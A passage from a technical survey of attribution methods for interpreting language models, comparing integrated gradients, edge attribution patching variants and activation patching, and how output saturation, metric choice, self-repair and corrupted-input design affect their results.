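How well integrated gradients worked also depended on how the network did its task. Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until the string no longer contained any of the pairs. In the network with counters, this meant removing 47.5% of the string when letters were scored by integrated gradients, close to the best possible 42.7%, and 65.7% when they were scored by gradient-times-input. In a second network, which gave the same answers by tracking a state instead of counting, the figure for integrated gradients was 94.9%, about the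 same as for random deletion.

Integrated gradients gave blank heatmaps for a third network, which predicted the next closing bracket. Hao attributes the blanks to extreme saturation. If the logit differs between the all-zero baseline and the real string, completeness implies that at least one bracket must have a nonzero exact score. The blanks would then come from approximating the integral with a sum that skipped the narrow region where the network's output changes, as in the sigmoid running from −100 to 100.

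### Integrated gradients for internal components

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to the connections between components to find the sub-network behind a behaviour. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with actual activation patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The squared correlation was only 0.27. As the activation moved from its original value to the replacement, the target followed a curve, and a straight-line estimate overshot it.

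EAP-IG, the method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that averages gradients over blends of the original prompt x and an altered prompt x′, scores the connection from component u to component v as

$$A_{u\to v} = \big(h_u(x')-h_u(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_v^{\text{in}}}\right|_{x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')}$$

where $h_u$ is the output of u, $h_v^{\text{in}}$ is the input to v, and the blending takes place in the embeddings. With m = 1 this is ordinary EAP.

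These scores do not in general satisfy completeness. Only the embeddings move along a straight line, while an internal activation may change abruptly at one point on the path. The formula multiplies the component's total change by an average gradient, instead of multiplying each part of the change by the gradient at that point. The two calculations agree if the activation or the target changes at a steady rate, which is rarely true of a saturated network.

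EAP-IG still found better sub-networks than EAP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared the two methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when activations from the altered prompt replace those on every connection outside the sub-network. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. In subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's sub-networks failed completely until they contained 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.

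The results across tasks suggest that output saturation near p = 1 was not the main obstacle. The gap between the methods was large for subject–verb agreement and for naming categories, as in "diamonds, and other". On those tasks, the right answers had a total probability only 0.16 and 0.21 higher on average than the wrong ones, so their total averaged at most about 0.6. On a year-completion task, where this probability difference was 0.81, EAP-IG led by only about 0.1 in faithfulness.

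Finding a faithful sub-network also does not require accurate scores. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching on every task, higher than EAP's. But compared with EAP, its estimation errors were only slightly smaller, and its ranking of all the connections agreed less well with activation patching. Its advantage was among the 50 or so most important connections. That is enough to build a sub-network, but comparing a component's score across tokens requires the scores to be accurate.

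Five steps were enough for these tests, and three would have been nearly as good, although integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests that this may be because the two prompts are closer together than an image and a black square, or because faithfulness does not require an accurate integral.

### Taking the gradient at the altered prompt

An option that needs less compute is to take one gradient at the altered prompt, where the chosen token is often less likely. In the sigmoid example, this is the one-step sum with the gradient at the start, which gives 1.73 instead of 0.499. The score no longer vanishes, but it is more than three times too large. It estimates the effect on the output of restoring a component's original activation while the model runs on the altered prompt, which is a different intervention from disrupting the component while the model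 runs on the original.

Taking gradients only at the altered prompt has one advantage over integrating along a path. Because all the gradients come from a single point, log-probability and log-odds again produce the same ranking, and dividing the log-probability scores by 1−p at that prompt gives the log-odds scores. The method fails if the token is still almost certain under the altered prompt, as "ypus" would be in a prompt with different animals, or if attention is also saturated there.

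*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested the average of this gradient and the gradient at the original prompt, but not this gradient alone. Five-step EAP-IG outperformed the average only on subject–verb agreement. This weakens the case that intermediate points matter, at least for finding sub-networks in GPT-2 small. For the sigmoid, however, the average is 0.87, still well above the correct 0.499.

### Bending the path away from flat regions

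Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that the straight path spends too long in flat regions. For one connection they examined in the names task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so only the middle three fifths contributed much to the score.

Their method uses the model's gradients to build a path that starts at the original activation. Each step goes in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the altered activation. *IG2* (2024) had already used a gradient-built path, also called GradPath, to leave flat regions when scoring input features.

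The next table gives the faithfulness of sub-networks in GPT-2 small after removing 97.5% of the connections. The target is a difference between two logits for the tasks marked "logit" and a difference in probability for the others.

| Task | Target | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Logit | 56.9% | 62.4% | 80.1% |
| Capital to country | Logit | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Gender bias | Logit | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
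| Subject–verb agreement | Probability | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Categories | Probability | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| Years | Probability | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

EAP-GP's lead in the names task depends heavily on the size of the sub-network. With 98.1% of the connections removed, EAP-GP scored 65.2% and EAP-IG 65.1%, and with 99% removed, EAP-IG was slightly ahead. In the larger GPT-2 XL, with about 97.6% removed, the three methods were within two percentage points of each other. Zhang and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the years task. EAP-GP leads by 99.8% to 97.6% in their main comparison, but EAP-IG leads in their detailed results, as in the table. EAP-GP's lead was more consistent in the categories task, where it held at every sub-network size in all three GPT-2 models.

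The names task also gives the clearest evidence about which kind of saturation the method addresses. Its metric is the difference between two logits, which bypasses the final softmax, so the flat stretches at both ends of the path must come from inside the network. EAP-GP's gain on this task supports choosing a path that avoids internal saturation, but it doesn't show whether the method helps with the softmax's factor 1−p.

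Completeness holds for any smooth path from baseline to input, including a bent one, but different paths divide the total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the choice still depends on assumptions.

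However, EAP-GP's formula departs from a true path integral because it averages the gradients along the bent path and then multiplies by the straight-line difference between the two activations. Each step also has a fixed length, so the formula doesn't ensure that five steps end at the altered activation. The scores can still rank connections well, but their sum may not match the change in the target, so the analyst can't use the usual check on accuracy.

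EAP-GP is the slowest of the three methods. In the names task, it took 232.5 seconds, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. An analyst who wants separate scores for every generated token has to repeat the calculation for each one. Zhang and colleagues also found that faithfulness sometimes fell when they used more than five steps.

### Replications and criticisms in 2026

EAP-IG is still widely used, often on the grounds that it overcomes saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which edits facts stored in language models, uses it because a fully active neuron can have a gradient near zero and still be important, which is again a concern about saturation inside the network.

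*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) independently compares EAP and EAP-IG on anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. With a logit difference as the target, EAP-IG found more faithful sub-networks than EAP in seven of eight combinations of model and type of anchor. Its sub-networks also remained more faithful after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On one type of anchor, EAP's score fell from 0.958 to 0.840 in a Llama model after tuning, while EAP-IG's score stayed above 0.91 in every tuned model.

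Other results are less favourable to integrated gradients. When *FlyHack* matched the baseline to the replacement by an average, integrated gradients ranked 127 of the truly most important connections well down the list, compared with 72 for plain attribution patching. In the Jacobian Scopes benchmark, integrated gradients did worse than the best Scope in most settings.

*Beyond Patching* objects to the altered prompts themselves, because they take effort to design and a different design for the same task can lead to a different sub-network. Its method instead collects gradients from paraphrases of the original prompt and looks for directions they share, so it needs no altered prompt or integration path. It matched or beat EAP and EAP-IG on the six GPT-2 small tasks in the paper's main comparison, and on four of them it did better among the ten highest-ranked heads. Gradients at unaltered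 prompts can therefore be enough to find important heads, but the method pools many prompts, so it cannot score a single generated token.

None of these comparisons varied the confidence of the chosen token. Most used targets that bypass the final softmax, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies EAP-IG to the log-probability of the correct answer, so its scores contain the varying factor 1−p(α). The forward passes at the blended prompts already give p(α), so an analyst using this method could record it, divide each gradient by 1−p(α) and see whether the ranking changes, without running the model again.

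## Whether activation patching avoids the problem

Activation patching uses no gradient, so vanishing gradients cannot affect it. But it still measures effects with an output metric, and probability and log-probability are both nearly flat at confident tokens. Measuring in log-odds or logit differences fixes this. Even with these metrics, a single patch can understate a component's role when other components share its function or make up for its loss.

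### Removing three units of log-odds

Suppose that patching a component lowers the chosen token's log-odds by d, and that the token's probability was p beforehand. Since log p = −log(1+e^(−ℓ)), where ℓ is the log-odds, the log-probability falls by

$$\log\big(1+(1-p)(e^{d}-1)\big)$$

The table applies this to a component worth 3 units.

| | Token with p = 0.6 | Token with p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
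| Probability after the patch | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Fall in log-odds | 3 | 3 |
| Fall in log-probability | 2.16 | 0.019 |
| Fall in probability | 0.53 | 0.019 |

The effect of patching on log-probability is about 114 times smaller at the confident token, whereas a gradient would be 400 times smaller. Patching is less affected by output saturation because a large change moves the output partway back towards the steep part of the curve. The component would have to contribute 6.9 units for patching to lower the probability from 0.999 to 0.5.

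At a single token, all three metrics still rank the components in the same order, because probability and log-probability fall whenever the log-odds do. However, they give different relative effect sizes. Suppose patching one component lowers the log-odds by 5, and patching any one of ten others lowers them by 1. The large component then has 33% of the total effect in log-odds, but in log-probability it has 44% at p = 0.6 and 89% at p = 0.999. Measured in log-probability, the model therefore seems to rely on many components at one token and on a single one at the next. Normalising does not help, because the effects are not all scaled by the same factor. This may explain some of the concentration on a single head that Mishra found at near-certain answers.

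When the model is confident, patching has almost no measured effect on log-probability for components that work against the chosen token. If removing one raises the token's log-odds by 3, the log-probability rises by 0.48 at p = 0.6 but by only 0.00095 at p = 0.999, because it is already close to its maximum of zero. At p = 0.999, removing an equally strong component that supports the token changes the log-probability about 20 times as much.

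An analyst can remove the distortion from saturation without rerunning the model by converting the probabilities before and after each patch to log-odds. The saved values only need enough precision to keep 1−p from rounding to zero.

### Two components that share the work

Suppose that two components each contribute 5 units of log-odds at a token with p = 0.999. Removing either one lowers the probability to 0.87 and reduces the log-probability by about 0.14. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.04 and reduces the log-probability by about 3.14, which is 11 times the sum of the two separate effects. In log-odds the effects are 5, 5 and 10, so the contributions add up. The components look like backups for each other only because the effects are measured in log-probability.

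When two components are really redundant, either alone can supply the same 5 units, so removing one changes the log-odds by 0 and removing both changes them by 5. Single patches are then uninformative under any output metric, because the output doesn't change. Patching the components both singly and together, and measuring the effects in log-odds, distinguishes redundancy from saturation.

The components that patching finds also depend on its direction. Noising puts activations from an altered (corrupted) input into a run on the original. Denoising puts original activations into a run on the corrupted input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare redundant components to an OR gate, where either input is enough. Noising one input of an OR gate has no effect because the other still works, whereas denoising either one restores the output. For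 an AND gate, which needs both inputs, the reverse holds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this and also reports that both directions find components whose effects are additive. Most methods for finding sub-networks use noising, so they tend to miss redundant components.

Noising and denoising can give very different results in a real model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect. In GPT-2 small's names task, the attention head with the largest denoising effect, 2.575, had a noising effect of only 0.294, so its rank fell from first to twelfth. The paper shows that the interaction depends on how far the patch moves the component, how far changing the input moves everything that bypasses it, and how curved the output is in between.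 Log-probability adds more curvature at the softmax. In the example of two 5-unit components, that added curvature accounts for the entire excess over the sum.

### Studies of patching metrics

Much of the standard advice on metrics comes from studies of older models in 2023 and 2024. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) asked GPT-2 XL to complete facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the prompt by substituting another landmark. They restored the original MLP outputs five layers at a time and added up the effects at each token of the landmark's name. The total at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured a logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so switching metrics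 changed which position had the larger total effect.

The corrupted prompt makes the original answer improbable. At low probabilities, probability grows almost exponentially with the logit, so large effects count for disproportionately more than small ones. This is more likely to be the main cause than saturation near p = 1, which is unlikely because GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of these prompts correctly.

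Zhang and Nanda also found that probability has a floor, the counterpart to the ceiling at confident tokens. In the names task, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so restoring a head that works against it could lower the probability by at most 0.03 on average. Patching detected only one of the two known heads of this kind when they measured probability, but it detected both when they measured logit difference.

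Heimersheim and Nanda compare the metrics on GPT-2 medium's completion of "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". In their patching plot, log-probability levels off after layer 17, while the logit difference can still change. They describe log-probability as a linear measure of the model's confidence except close to p = 1. They trust logit difference most, but note that if the corrupted prompt makes a wrong answer very likely, any patch that damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement. Log-odds are less prone to this error. If a model with GPT-2's vocabulary gave every token the same probability, each token's log-odds would be about −10.8, so general damage raises the chosen token's log-odds only if they started lower than that.

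*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies how Llama 2 avoids a correct answer that its instructions forbid. An appendix contains the clearest early argument for using log-odds. Raising a token's logit by 9.22 can move its probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of less than one percentage point in probability and only 0.01 in log-probability. The paper therefore scores each component by its effect on the log-odds of the answer, counting upper- and lower-case spellings as one.

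Probability is worth keeping as a second metric. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched models answering multiple-choice questions and reported both logits and probabilities. Logits show when a component pushes an answer down, which is hard to see in probabilities that are already near zero. Probabilities show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and are unaffected by changes that add the same amount to every logit. Using both also shows whether a large change in a logit makes a practical difference to the output.

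Papers in 2026 still use different metrics for activation patching. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) scores attention heads by the change in the expected token's probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the logit of the model's original answer minus the average logit of nine alternatives. *Beyond Patching* reports a difference in probability alongside a logit difference, because a measure bounded between −1 and 1 is easier to compare across prompts, but the probability difference saturates because of those same bounds.

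Answers of several tokens need extra care. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models reading values from bar charts, feeds each complete answer into the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The metric is the original answer's total minus a counterfactual answer's total. At the first token where the answers differ, this equals a logit difference, because the preceding text is the same and the softmax denominators cancel. After that token, the preceding texts differ and the denominators no longer cancel. If the answers were "platypus" and "armadillo", each split into two tokens, the metric would capture the choice between "plat" and "arma" well but would be almost insensitive to whatever makes "ypus" follow "plat".

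### Later components that compensate

When researchers remove a component, later ones often change in ways that partly restore the output. When GPT-2 small has to pick the right name, three attention heads copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. These effects are measured in logits, before the final softmax, so the softmax cannot explain them.

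*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this compensation on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. In Pythia-1B, on a million tokens, many heads were partly repaired on average, but the amount for a single head varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was so large that removing the head improved the prediction. This makes patching effects much harder to compare between tokens, because a head could make the same direct contribution at "plat" and "ypus" and still have different patching effects, even in log-odds.

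Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation layer. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the layer divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Let S be the divisor before the patch, S′ the divisor after it, z the correct token's logit and ΔD the change in the head's direct contribution. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

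The first term is the repair, which is proportional to the existing logit. If S/S′ is 1.02, a logit of 5 gains 0.1 and a logit of 15 gains 0.3. For log-odds, a small change in the divisor produces a repair proportional to the chosen token's lead over its rivals. Since that lead tends to grow with confidence, this repair should be larger at confident tokens, although Rushing and Nanda did not test that. They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is rough.

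Compensation need not mean that a dormant component has switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components involved were already opposing the removed one, and that the patch releases this opposition. They studied four models judging statements as true or false, and varied the signal in one or two key neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its original strength, at 0 it is absent and at −1 it is reversed. Within that range, the contribution of a later neuron or other small unit r followed a straight line:

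$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope γ means that the unit opposes the key neurons even in an unmodified run. Of the 81 units that the key neurons could influence, 52 had clearly negative slopes and 16 had clearly positive ones. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, which counts against a backup that turns on only past a threshold. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, though the tasks and measures differ. The experiments covered one task at one output token, so they do not show whether the slopes change between generated tokens.

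Opposition between components is common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened at an average of 12.4 layers when the current token was a line break and 7.6 when it was "sustainability". Brackets, numbers and punctuation were also near the high end. These are input tokens, not predicted ones, so the result does not link correction to output confidence. But it suggests that compensation for a patched layer differs systematically between kinds of token.

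The response can also change as more components are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) takes Pythia-410M and removes ten heads that retrieve information, one after another. The net response from backup heads grows, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens lose nearly all their effect. The response to the first removal is therefore a poor predictor of the response to the tenth.

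Gong and colleagues search for backup heads directly by measuring how much a head's effect on the logits grows once the primary heads are removed. This separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. But their score weights changes in the logits by the original output probabilities. The variance formula given earlier for Fisher Scope shows that this weighting brings back the factor 1−p, which distorts comparisons between tokens. Unweighted logit changes avoid the factor and did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.905.

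Not every mechanism has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes from four models the sub-network each uses to tell living things from objects, then searches the rest of each network with the same method and finds no replacement of any strength. It notes that a backup spread over many connections could have escaped the search.

Even in the standard example, backup heads behave less consistently than first reported. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of GPT-2 small's backup heads had about the same effect with or without the primary heads. When the primary heads were removed, the effect of a fourth grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and a fifth went from lowering the right name's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Their patches used activations from other prompts, while the original study used averages, which may explain some of the disagreement.

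### Choosing a corrupted input for a forced token

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. This makes forced tokens hard to study with patching, because many natural changes to the input leave them forced. In the platypus line, as with the baselines for integrated gradients, replacing only the earlier animals barely changes the probability of "ypus". Nearly every patch from that input will accurately show a small effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that no component is responsible for "ypus".

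The table lists some alternatives for the two confident tokens in the line.

| Token | Change to the input | What the patches trace |
|---|---|---|
| "ypus" | Replace the earlier animals | What the list adds once "plat" is known |
| "ypus" | Replace "plat" with the start of another animal's name | How the model completes this particular word |
| Closing bracket | Replace the opening round bracket with a square one | Which type of bracket is open |
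| Closing bracket | Replace the opening bracket with a comma | Whether any bracket is open |

The second and third changes also provide a natural competing token, such as the ending of the other animal's name or a square closing bracket, so the analyst can use a logit difference. Wiegreffe and colleagues did something similar with multiple-choice questions. They moved the correct answer to a different position, which changed the right letter from A to B without changing the question.

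Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example, close to a forced word ending, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. Replacing "Nobel" alone, and then "Peace" alone, shows which part depends on which word.

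In experiments, the way the prompt is corrupted changes which heads activation patching identifies as important. In the names task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the right name when they corrupted the second mention of the other name. When they instead corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that one head ranked second when unrelated names replaced all the names in the prompt, but fell outside the top 26 when two names swapped roles.

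An analyst who corrupts "plat" to study "ypus" and the opening bracket to study the closing one will get different profiles for the two tokens, even if only the corruption differs. A fairer comparison applies the same set of changes at every output token. It is also useful to know which changes have no effect on a token, as when changing the opening bracket does not affect "ypus".

Researchers often express a patch's effect as a fraction of the gap between the two inputs:

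$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{original}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where M is the metric. When the corrupted input leaves the token forced, the denominator is close to zero and R becomes unstable. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.998, the gap is 0.001 in log-probability but 0.69 in log-odds. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which uses a logit difference, drops prompt pairs with small denominators and in one test keeps 229 of 256. With log-probability as the metric, the same precaution could remove most of the confident tokens.

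Replacing activations with zeros or averages requires no second prompt, but it makes the size of the intervention hard to control. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original input and 1 on a corrupted one, setting it to zero moves it 1.5 times as far as patching would. If at another token the original value is also 3 but the corrupted value is 2.5, setting it to zero moves it six times as far. Ahmad and colleagues make this point about all the usual replacements: the size of the change depends on the data and differs from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zeros, because they can greatly change the norm of the residual stream. Denoising starts from a corrupted input, where the token may be less certain, but this helps only if the corruption has lowered the token's probability.

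### What log-odds leave unsettled

Log-odds remove the ceiling at p = 1, but they do not make effects perfectly additive. In the earlier example, component A suppresses one rival and B suppresses another. Their separate effects on the log-odds add up to 2.40, but removing both lowers the log-odds by only 2, because the stronger rival dominates the total. In the *Forbidden Facts* experiments, components patched together instead had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The method held all later components fixed, so compensation cannot explain the difference, which must arise in the final normalisation layer or in the way log-odds combine the logits.

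Large effects can mislead as well as small ones, particularly when researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case in which one direction differs between the two inputs without affecting the output, while another could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs. Patching along a mixture of the two uses the difference in the first direction to change the value along the second, which activates a pathway the model was not using. Replacing the whole activation avoids this error because the second direction keeps its value.

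Redundancy also limits what a successful patching experiment can show. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that backup components make it hard to claim that a recovered sub-network is the only one that could explain a behaviour. Patching could yield different sub-networks for two tokens because the analyst found a different component of a redundant pair each time.

None of these studies sorted patching effects by the probability of the token being explained, so it is unknown whether later components compensate more strongly at confident tokens. If they do, a head with a constant direct contribution would have a smaller patching effect at those tokens, even when measured in log-odds, and the drop would look just like a mechanism switch.
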